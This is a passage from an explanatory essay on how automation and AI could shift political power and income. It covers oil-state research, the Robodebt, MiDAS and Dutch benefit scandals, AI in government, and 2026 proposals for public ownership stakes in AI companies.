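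Ross examined three ways oil might have this effect. Governments could use the money to keep taxes low and buy support, or to pay for security forces. Growth based on oil might also fail to bring the social changes, such as better education, that help democracy elsewhere. Ross found at least limited support for all three. The idea that people demand less of their government when taxes are low is based mainly on the history of early modern England and France, where rulers who wanted more tax had to accept parliaments. Ross cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes led to demands for democracy in the Middle East, although heavy taxes did cause revolts.

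A larger problem is that oil states may differ from other states in ways that Ross didn't measure. When he compared each country only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. His measure can also mislead, because a country that fails to develop other industries will depend more on oil even if it doesn't have much.

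In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tried to solve these problems by following countries over a much longer period, from 1800 to 2006. They found no sign that resources made countries less democratic. They judged that 45 of 53 states that relied on resources had benefited or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (*The Big Oil Change*, 2014) reran this analysis and concluded that both sides were partly right. Countries produced very little oil for most of those two centuries. Even in 1949, only four produced more than $100 worth per person in 2007 prices. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized their assets or imposed new contracts. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice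 the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of producers with more than $500 of oil per person.

The effect since 1980 remains when Andersen and Ross compare each country with itself over time. They also point out that Haber and Menaldo looked at whether oil states became more democratic, when they should have asked whether these states kept up with other countries. Most oil states did become slightly more democratic, but by less than other countries did.

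This is the most convincing explanation of the disagreement, and it suggests that oil affects politics when the government gets the money. Some doubt remains because many dictatorships fell around the end of the Cold War, and those in the Middle East, where much of the oil is, may have survived for reasons other than oil. The pattern also differs between regions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich Latin American countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that their dictatorships were more likely to become democracies.

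Most of the evidence is about how dictatorships survive. In his review *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. In an earlier paper, he notes that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. In his model, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Automation may therefore be safer in rich democracies than in poor dictatorships.

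### Who gets the money in Norway, Kuwait and Nigeria

Oil states also differ greatly in whom they pay. The export figures below come from Ross and are for 1995, except Nigeria's, which is for 1991.

| | Fuel exports as a share of GDP | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 13% | Nearly all legal residents, through public services |
| Kuwait | 46% | Citizens, through government jobs, services and subsidies |
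| Nigeria | 45% | Politicians, officials and contractors |

Norway's government takes most of the profit from its oil fields and uses the returns on its oil fund to help pay for public services. Foreigners who live and work there legally can use most of the same services as Norwegians. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so voters could insist on a share from the start.

Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, who found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants who had previously had some influence over them. Even so, Kuwaiti citizens pay no income tax, get free health care and usually work for the state.

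About two-thirds of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, and few can ever become citizens. They do most of the building, cleaning and nursing, but they get little of the oil money beyond their wages, and they normally have to leave when their right to work ends. The state therefore gives the least to the people whose work Kuwait needs most, which counts against a simple version of the theory, in which governments provide for whoever is useful. A migrant builder is useful, but his employer can easily replace him, and he has no vote and little chance to organise. In an automated economy, a great deal may depend on who counts as a citizen when the government starts sharing out the income from machines.

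Nigeria relied on oil about as heavily as Kuwait but had far more people to share it with. By Andersen and Ross's count, Kuwait produced more than $500 of oil and gas per person in 1970, while Nigeria produced less than $100. Nigeria's federal, state and local governments divide the revenue by a formula, but corruption has diverted a lot of it, and most Nigerians see little benefit. Regular elections since 1999 have not solved this. Voters also need courts, auditors and honest officials to track where the revenue goes.

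### Where the comparison with machines fails

Income from automated production would resemble oil income in that a few people could produce it while everyone else could only hope for a share. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is based on this similarity. But even the richest oil states still need people. Kuwait needs nurses to run its hospitals, and its rulers need loyal citizens to serve as officials and soldiers. Some of the money they give citizens may be meant to keep them loyal. A ruler with automated offices and a robot army wouldn't need to pay for loyalty, so governments may provide less for their people after automation than oil states do now.

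Other differences suggest that people may fare better under automation than in oil states. Oil reserves are hard to replace and oil prices can collapse, while income from machines could keep growing. A government could then give people more each year without taking a larger share from anyone. AI may also arrive first in rich democracies, whereas the strongest evidence about oil's effects comes from countries that were already dictatorships.

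It also matters who receives machine income first. Oil seems to have had little effect on democracy while foreign companies kept the profits, but people in the oil countries saw little of that money either, so leaving machine income to private firms may not be harmless. If AI companies keep most of what their machines earn, the government still has to tax them, and it may come to depend on a few very large taxpayers. Unlike an oil field, a company's next data centre can be built in another country to avoid the tax.

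### Payments to people who cannot work

Trammell and Ho write in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) that the argument that governments will abandon unproductive people "may be too fatalistic". Nearly every developed country supports large numbers of poor, disabled and elderly people whose labour has little market value. OECD countries spend an average of about 8 percent of GDP on public pensions, making pensions one of their governments' largest expenses.

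But pensioners are an imperfect test. Besides having votes, most of them worked for decades, and many feel they have paid for their pensions. A generation that had never worked could still vote, but it couldn't claim to have earned anything. Nor would the owners of machines expect to join it, the way today's workers expect to become pensioners.

People who have been severely disabled from birth are a better test. Many have never worked and cannot organise protests, yet rich countries support them. Sympathy and family ties must explain much of this. Self-interest may explain some of it, because anyone could become disabled or have a disabled child.

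Through foreign aid, governments give a limited amount to strangers who neither vote nor work in their country. Rich countries give roughly 0.3 percent of their national income in aid, a small fraction of what they spend on their own pensioners. If their economies grew twentyfold, the same share would equal 6 percent of today's national income. How much that would help people would depend on how the price of basic goods had changed.

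Trammell and Ho explain how payments could last even if nobody needed the recipients. Suppose ten owners each earn 100 a year and pay 10 in tax, half of which goes to courts and police and half to people without property. An owner who refuses to pay saves 10 but is fined 50, because the other nine fund the courts that punish him. The others pay for the same reason. Economists call this an equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone.

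But if all ten owners agreed to keep the courts and drop the payments, each would save 5 a year. Trammell and Ho describe a similar way to sustain payments without any government, in which owners cooperate only with others who give money to the rest of the population. They accept that a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end this arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes to rely on it. AI negotiators could make a bargain to stop the payments easier to reach, just as they could help thousands of companies agree to protect people. The argument therefore shows that payments could continue indefinitely, but it is no reason to think that they probably will.

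### Power without work

Trammell and Patel argue that the power to back people's claims can come from being needed for production or from being able to disrupt it, and that many people may still be able to disrupt production when they are no longer needed for it. They think trying to keep human labour essential by steering technology is hopeless. They suggest that a society might have to spread power on purpose once work no longer does so, just as people have to exercise on purpose now that physical work no longer keeps them fit.

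This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the poor have influence only because they can revolt. But the model also predicts that when the threat of revolt is constant, the elite will make payments to the poor instead of giving them the vote, as happened in Bismarck's Germany. People who could always disrupt the economy might therefore live comfortably but still have no say in its laws.

Power of this kind would also be dangerous. Trammell and Patel want people to have enough of it to demand a say in how laws are made and resources are divided, and hope that nobody has enough to cripple the world. They don't explain how to keep it between those limits. A government that feared disruption would have an excuse to watch everyone closely, and a few violent people could harm many people who had threatened nobody. The old and the very ill would benefit least directly, because they could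 rarely threaten disruption themselves and would still depend on others to speak for them.

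## What happened when governments automated benefits and debts

Governments have long used automated administration, in which software applies rules on benefits, taxes and debts to individual cases while people still make and enforce the rules. Some of these systems took money from hundreds of thousands of people who owed nothing, while others paid people who had never applied. Most of these systems are far simpler than modern AI. Australia's Robodebt, the largest failure, mainly divided a year's pay by 26 to estimate a person's fortnightly income.

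### How Robodebt invented debts

Australian benefits for people on low incomes depend on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings to the benefits agency, while employers report each worker's pay to the tax office over a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt, an automated system that ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the two records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread a person's annual pay evenly over 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than what the person had reported for a fortnight, the system treated them as having under-reported. Anyone who couldn't disprove this received a demand for repayment.

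Suppose a casual warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and then the work ends. In each of the other 13 fortnights, she correctly reports no earnings and receives a benefit of A$550. Under a simplified version of the rules, she would lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar she earned above A$100 in a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefits | Her actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
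|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit received | A$550 | A$550 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed debt comes to A$5,850, and a 10 percent penalty raises it to A$6,435. She owes nothing.

Averaging is harmless for someone who earns the same amount all year, but few people on benefits do. Students were especially likely to be misjudged because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to an Austaxpolicy article by an expert who wrote a report on averaging. A student's holiday wages could therefore appear as income during term.

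### Why recipients had to prove their innocence

The department was already comparing tax and benefit records before it automated debt recovery. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report he wrote as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports that this found about 300,000 mismatches a year. Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, making employers hand over detailed pay records. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 reviews, 39 times as many as staff had investigated each year. It stopped asking employers for records, although it still had the legal power to do so, and told recipients to find the evidence themselves.

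A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, later examined the scheme. According to its report, quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a mismatch had previously been only a reason to ask questions, but under Robodebt it was enough to establish a debt unless the recipient contradicted it. Reviews went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had gone out of business. The department also deliberately left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

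Many recipients never responded. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent made contact, and some of the rest had probably moved house or thought their dealings with the agency were over. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the budget package that included Robodebt, mostly through Robodebt itself. Those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. So the department left most of its investigators' work undone instead of automating it, and charged recipients who couldn't do that work themselves.

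### How it ended

In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

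Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing that proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission called this serious corrupt conduct but referred neither official for prosecution, because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

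Several checks on the government failed to stop the scheme. Glenn's report criticised the letters and the website but judged the debts accurate on the information the department had. But the department had stopped collecting the information that would have shown the debts were wrong. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department went on averaging everyone else's pay. There were about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). By then, the press had already reported the false debts widely.

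Litigation finally forced the government to change the process. In September 2019, while a test case was before the Federal Court, the Solicitor-General advised the government that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November and conceded the case. In 2020 it settled a class action and cut all debts based on averaging to zero. The royal commission later established who had known what.

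Victims received about A$112 million from the first settlement in 2022. Their lawyers appealed after further evidence emerged, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose an individual assessment can expect payment from mid-2028, which for some will be about twelve years after the first letter.

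### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system that automatically issued findings of fraud from 2013 to 2015. MiDAS spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. When records didn't match, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated silence as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 faced a bill of $15,000 before interest.

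The state later re-examined about 22,000 findings that no person had checked and found 93 percent of them wrong. Among findings where staff had played some part, 44 percent were still wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the second error rate suggests that an official who reviews the software's findings but mostly trusts them may catch only some of the errors.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, people made the decisions that caused most of the harm. The tax authority chose which claims its staff should check with a self-learning model, which used foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials then applied an extremely strict rule. For example, a parent who could document only €800 of her €1,000 share of childcare costs could have to repay the full €9,000 that the state had covered.

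The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Human officials handled the parents' cases and the parents had a right of appeal, but this helped little while officials and judges believed the law left them no choice.

### Benefits that people didn't have to claim

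Governments can also compare records to find people who are not receiving benefits they qualify for. In 2016 Portugal began matching electricity companies' customer lists with tax and social security records, and cut poorer households' bills without waiting for them to apply. The number receiving the discount rose from roughly 150,000 to more than 700,000 within about a year. American states match school registers with food assistance records. In the 2016–17 school year, this provided free school meals, without an application, to about 92 percent of children in households that received food assistance.

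Britain has required employers to enrol most workers in a pension since 2012. The share of eligible employees saving in one rose from 55 percent that year to 88 percent in 2021. Making enrolment the default caused most of this rise, and the software only made the policy cheap to run.

Automated benefits don't reach everyone. In 2021 the American tax agency sent monthly payments for about 61 million children, mostly using tax returns it already held. Many of the poorest parents had never filed a return and had to register first, so some missed out. The system worked for most families, but they lost the money when Congress let the payments lapse at the end of the year.

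### Why the results were so different

The harmful and helpful systems were technically similar. Both compared databases and acted on the result, but they differed in what happened to a person who did nothing.

| System | Result if the person did nothing |
|---|---|
| Robodebt | A debt, often with a 10 percent penalty |
| MiDAS | A finding of fraud and a fourfold penalty |
| Portugal's electricity discount | A lower bill |
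| British workplace pensions | Savings, including money from the employer |

Officials' aims largely explain this. Australia's government wanted to recover money, so it searched for overpayments, though the same records might also have revealed underpayments. But a kind purpose isn't enough to prevent harm. The Dutch benefit was meant to help parents work, and it ruined many of them because the government paid it in advance and reclaimed the money harshly.

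Whether an agency gains from checking debts also depends on who pays for its mistakes. Suppose 100 people have mismatched records, of whom 60 owe A$2,000 each and 40 owe nothing. If the agency checks everyone's payslips, at A$100 a person, it collects A$120,000 and keeps A$110,000. If it skips the checks and bills all 100, and half of the people who owe nothing pay anyway, it keeps A$160,000, which is A$50,000 more. But if a court later makes it refund those 20 people and pay each another A$2,000 in compensation, it ends up with A$80,000, which is A$30,000 less than if it had checked.

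Having to pay compensation can give governments a reason to make automated systems accurate, but only if the bill comes soon enough to affect the people who design them. Robodebt's planners had to deliver savings within five years, and a later government is paying much of the compensation.

A right to human review would have helped the warehouse worker if an official had phoned her employer. It is much less helpful to people who never open the letter, and individual appeals can leave the faulty rule in place. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that agencies publish their algorithms for outside experts to examine, and that a public body audit automated decisions as a whole.

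### What AI systems do in government now

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI avatar, as the minister for public procurement. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's website. Rama promised that it would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that procurement was never going to be left entirely to Diella.

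Later statements are more modest. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister describes AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with doubts will be able to check the process by hand (Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*). None of this shows that an AI system has awarded a contract by itself. Even an incorruptible program wouldn't help much if corrupt people could choose its instructions, and prosecutors are investigating the agency that developed Diella for allegedly rigging tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports.

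In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to draft laws and suggest amendments. The government forecast that this would make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. The prime minister also said that an AI system would join the cabinet in January 2026 as an advisory member, a role that carries no vote.

Several of the better documented uses come from the United States. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, used a language model to list contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel. ProPublica, a news organisation that obtained the code, reported that the model had valued some contracts at $34 million when they were worth as little as $35,000. Officials said people reviewed the list before anyone cancelled a contract. ProPublica also reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation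 had used Google's Gemini to help draft an aviation rule. The federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, has begun giving staff AI agents that search and summarise case files, but staff still decide the cases.

The clearest example in benefits is a trial that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain procedures. A clinician must review each refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they profit from refusals, much as Robodebt's budget depended on finding debts. A patient who is wrongly refused has to appeal or go without the procedure.

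### Rights to an explanation and a human decision

European Union law gives people the strongest general protection. Its data protection regulation bars organisations from using software alone to make decisions that seriously affect a person, with exceptions, such as when a law permits it and protects the person's interests. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a computer-generated score can count as such a decision if others rely on it heavily. In 2025 it added that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. The EU's AI Act will also give people a right to an explanation when high-risk systems, including those that assess benefit claims, contribute to a decision, but its main duties for such systems do not apply yet.

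Britain loosened its data protection rules in 2025 to allow more decisions by software alone, but people can still contest these decisions and ask for a human to intervene. The United States has no general right of this kind. However, its Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that the government must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments, and this applies whether a clerk or a program made the decision.

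Australia's government promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in its 2023 response to the royal commission. From December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. The warehouse worker would not have learned from such a general notice that the agency had averaged her pay.

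Most of these rights depend on having a capable person available to review the decision. If an agency has ten reviewers for a million decisions a year and 1 percent of people ask for a review, each reviewer has 1,000 cases a year, or about four per working day. If 10 percent ask, each has 40 a day, which leaves about 12 minutes per case. People still have a legal right to a review, but the reviewer can do little more than confirm the software's decision.

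### Government with few human officials

Modern AI could prevent some of these failures. A language model could read the worker's payslips, write to her employer and explain the calculation in her own language, all for less than an investigator's wage. Robodebt's designers skipped these steps because staff were expensive. Cheap AI would remove that excuse, but a government would still have to want to take the steps. AI could also make errors harder to find. Anyone who knew Robodebt's method could see what was wrong with dividing by 26, but a language model's mistakes may follow no rule that a lawyer could challenge.

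The scandals also happened while states still needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need keeps states serving people, but it did not protect the victims, most of whom were poor or out of work. Governments could wrong them without losing everyone else's cooperation. Being needed may therefore already offer only weak protection to people whose work is in low demand. However, Portugal and Britain automated benefits for people who had little power to insist on them.

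These cases provide little evidence about AI systems with aims of their own, because human officials chose to average incomes, to treat a failure to reply as fraud and to reclaim whole benefits over small sums. No country has yet put machines in charge of its legislature, courts and police, so the scandals can't show how such a government would treat people.

Some of Robodebt's own staff objected, but the people who finally stopped the failures mostly worked outside the automated offices, as lawyers, judges, journalists and members of parliament. If AI systems did those jobs too, a worker with a false debt would depend on one system overruling another. An independent AI judge might cancel all 433,000 debts in an afternoon, where human courts took years. But if the agency that sent the demands also chose the judge and could replace it, the worker would have no independent body to appeal to.

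## Proposals to make everyone an owner

A family that relies on government payments can lose them whenever lawmakers change their minds, so owning part of the machines might be safer. In 2026 an American senator, the president and the head of OpenAI all said the public should get a stake in AI companies. Trammell and Ho compare such proposals by how much control over capital they would give people.

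### From gifts to off switches

If a company owned a thousand factory robots, its owners could give some of the profits away. Under a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state to everyone, the owners would keep the robots and pay tax on the profits. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, would hold some of the company's shares on the public's behalf. Under universal basic capital, each person would own shares and live on the dividends. People could also own particular robots and have a device that shuts those robots down.

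| Scheme | Who holds title | Who can stop the payments | If the company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The company's owners | The owners | The owners decide whether to keep giving |
| Universal basic income | The company's owners | The legislature | The state may lose the tax that funds the payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The legislature, or a company that pays no dividends | The fund keeps its shares and dividends |
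| Universal basic capital | Each person | A company that pays no dividends | Each person keeps their shares and dividends |
| Direct control over machines | Each person | Anyone who can disable the device or take the machines | The person can shut the machines down if the device still works |

Shares would probably be harder for a legislature to take away than a basic income, because it can end a basic income by leaving it out of the budget but would have to seize shares from millions of people at once.

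But individual ownership doesn't always give people more control. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic state that uses its fund's votes aggressively may have more influence over companies than millions of separate shareholders, who each have little reason to monitor managers. Individual shares may therefore protect people better from their government than a fund would, but less well from the companies.

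The state could also just give people cash and let them buy shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might not. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership may protect everyone, including people who would rather spend the money, from a few powerful owners. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than a small saver and can buy into private companies that small savers can't.

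If people get shares, the state has to decide whether they may sell them. A fund worth $7 trillion, divided among 340 million people, comes to about $20,600 each. Someone who sold their shares to pay off a debt might never be able to replace them once wages were gone. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from getting rid of shares in a badly run company.

Trammell and Ho admit that the last scheme on the scale might sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks. For example, if a tenth of citizens switched off a tenth of a country's power stations, hospitals might lose electricity. They include the scheme because shutting down machines could replace the strike, in which people shut down their own work.

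In a comment on *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* coauthor objects to relying on people's ability to cause havoc. He writes that biological weapons mostly endanger humans, so a state that runs on machines has little to fear from them. Off switches avoid this problem because they threaten the machines. But he also argues that a state would see a population with real power to disrupt it as a liability and try to reduce the danger. This would apply to people with off switches too.

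### What politicians and companies proposed in 2026

On 18 June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robots. Each would have to issue new shares to a federal fund, without payment, until the fund owned 50 percent of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so someone who had owned 10 percent of it would then own 5 percent. A company that also ran other businesses would have to split off its AI business within 90 days.

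Whenever a company later issued shares to staff or investors, it would have to give the fund an equal number. This would protect the fund from the dilution that gradually shrinks other passive owners' stakes. The fund would also get half of every new AI company whose sales passed $200 million, including private companies that an index fund can't buy.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would appoint its members from lists provided by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would cast the fund's votes and put as many representatives as it could on each company's board. The fund would get half of every class of share, so founders couldn't outvote it by keeping special shares with extra votes.

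Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Republicans lost Congress in November's midterm elections, but the bill expires when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Someone would then have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it. Sanders is still pressing Congress to act on AI, which he called a national emergency in a 2 December speech, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*.

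Trump likes the idea of a public stake too, though apparently a much smaller one. On 5 June he told reporters that it would make Americans partners in the AI revolution and make them rich. Axios' *Trump* (2026) describes the technology executives as surprised. Five days later he said he would soon meet the top 12 or 15 executives to discuss giving something back to the public, according to Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026). In November he was still speaking only of possibilities, telling the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, as Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) reports.

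His administration has meanwhile taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute think tank reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The best known is about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. The government bought most of these stakes to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and they are not a plan to pay citizens.

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. Futurism quotes the paper as suggesting that the fund invest in AI companies and the many other firms that use AI, and that its returns could go directly to citizens. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out together where the fund's first money would come from.

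The size of the public's stake is the hardest part to agree on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders in June that he wanted the public to own part of AI companies but couldn't support 50 percent, according to Fortune (2026). In July, news reports said he had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI and had suggested that other leading AI companies do the same. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) mentions a later report that Altman had privately rejected such a plan, so it is unclear what OpenAI would give.

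California Governor Gavin Newsom has issued an order on universal basic capital. A governor can order state agencies to work on a plan, but the legislature would have to provide the money to buy assets for everyone.

### How many Americans want this

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found 69 percent support for a bill that would "require artificial intelligence companies to transfer 50% of their stock" to a publicly owned fund. Each of the 1,690 American adults surveyed saw one of two versions of the question, and the 69 percent comes from the 849 people whose version attributed the bill only to "a Senator".

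The other 841 people read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64 percent of them were in favour. The gap between the two groups is small enough to be due to chance. About two-thirds of all respondents supported the proposal.

Much of this support was mild. In the version without Sanders's name, 21 percent supported the proposal strongly and 48 percent somewhat. The poll offered no "don't know" option, so people had to choose a side. The question also didn't mention that the transfer would halve the stakes of existing shareholders, who include many people saving for retirement.

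Support was lower on other questions. When the Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters about a federal sovereign wealth fund, without mentioning AI, 36 percent were in favour, 37 percent were against and 27 percent weren't sure. Only 10 percent could correctly say what such a fund was. In another poll from June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), people could choose any number of AI policies. Only 39.9 percent chose the most popular one, a tax on AI that would pay for a dividend. Most Americans seem open to sharing AI profits, but their support for any one plan could change once they hear its costs.

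### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

Sanders's fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current share prices, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. If it paid out 4 percent a year, a cautious rate for a fund meant to last, the payment would be:

$7 trillion × 4% ÷ 340 million people ≈ $820 a year each

The bill sets the payout rate at 5 percent, which gives $1,030 a year. If AI companies handed over 5 percent of their shares instead of 50, a 4 percent payout would give about $82 a year.

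At the 4 percent rate, Sanders's fund would pay the family in the first example (the nurse, the delivery driver, their child and the grandmother) a total of about $3,300. They would need $60,000 to make up for their lost wages, about 18 times as much.

Payments would rise if AI companies became more profitable, but perhaps more slowly than profits. Suppose investors now pay 40 times a year's profit for these companies because they expect profits to grow. Once profits have grown, investors may pay only 20 times a year's profit.

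| | Value of the fund | Payment per person | Payment to the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $7 trillion | $820 | $3,300 |
| Profits rise tenfold, shares cost 40 times profits | $70 trillion | $8,200 | $32,900 |
| Profits rise tenfold, shares cost 20 times profits | $35 trillion | $4,100 | $16,500 |
| Profits stay the same, shares cost 20 times profits | $3.5 trillion | $410 | $1,600 |

Even if profits rose tenfold, the family would be well short of its old income. It could live as well as before only if prices also fell a lot or it had other support. A fund of this kind is therefore a useful supplement while people still have jobs, but it would replace wages only if AI companies became many times larger.

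The scenario in the last row could also happen. The government's Intel shares, which cost $8.9 billion, rose in value to as much as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The bill would reduce the effect of such swings by basing each year's payment on the fund's average value over the year. Shares in companies that aren't on a stock exchange have no daily price, so the Treasury secretary would estimate their value. An administration that wanted larger payments before an election could choose a high estimate.

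The fund also needs cash to make payments. If shares cost 40 times annual profits, companies that paid out all their profits would give the fund only 2.5 percent of its shares' value each year, half of what a 5 percent payout requires. Cameron notes that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits. He argues that the government would have to sell shares to raise the cash, and would then lose the votes that were supposed to give the public control.

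This is a strong objection to the first years of the plan. The bill says no payout shall require the fund to sell shares, but it doesn't say where the cash would come from instead. The problem would shrink as the companies matured. If they were valued at 20 times their annual profits, paying out all those profits would just cover the 5 percent payout.

### What happened in Alaska and Norway

Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. In 2016, after falling oil prices caused a state budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000.

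One serving and two former state senators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017. It held that although the state constitution protects the fund's principal, the dividend is ordinary spending, which the legislature must approve each year and the governor can veto. Since then the dividend has depended on yearly political bargaining. It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in Sanders's bill.

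Alaskans thus kept their fund but lost part of their income from it. Their government still served them, because the money also paid for schools and other services that the same voters wanted. It has also paid the dividend every year for more than four decades. But Alaska's case shows that owning capital through the state doesn't guarantee anyone a particular payment, even when voters like it.

Sanders's fund would have the same weakness. The U.S. Senate bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund each year but does not require it to, so Congress would have to vote for the payments. The fund would also be less protected than Alaska's, because a later Congress could change the law and sell the shares, while Alaska would have to amend its constitution to spend the principal.

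Norway's fund, which the country set up in 1990 to invest its oil revenue, has been steadier. It now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). Under a 2001 guideline, the government should on average spend only the fund's expected return, which it put at 4 percent until 2017 and has put at 3 percent since. Three percent is about $11,700 a year per citizen, which the government spends on public services instead of sending out cheques.

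The guideline isn't part of Norway's constitution, and governments may spend more in bad years, as they did during the pandemic in 2020. The guideline has lasted mainly because the large parties agree on it. The fund invests outside Norway, in thousands of companies, so a crisis in one industry can't ruin it. Sanders's fund would own half of each company in a fairly small group, and most of them would lose value together if AI earned less than investors expected. OpenAI's idea of investing in many kinds of firm is closer to Norway's approach.

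Norway had spare oil money to save, but the US government spends more than it collects. When the Kent Clark Center asked economists about a federal wealth fund in *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, John Campbell of Harvard answered that the best use of government revenue is to pay down the national debt. Sanders's plan partly avoids this objection because the government would take the shares without borrowing to buy them. But the government could still sell the shares to reduce the debt, so keeping them is a bet that they will earn more than it pays in interest.

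### Taxes that could pay for it

A basic income and a fund that buys its shares both need tax revenue every year. Trammell and Patel compare the taxes that might still raise enough once nearly all income comes from capital.

One proposal would start with a high tax on capital that takes a larger share from larger fortunes. People would then save and invest less, which would do more harm than it does now because saving would determine how fast an automated economy grows. Its supporters would accept slower growth to keep both income and power from ending up with a few people.

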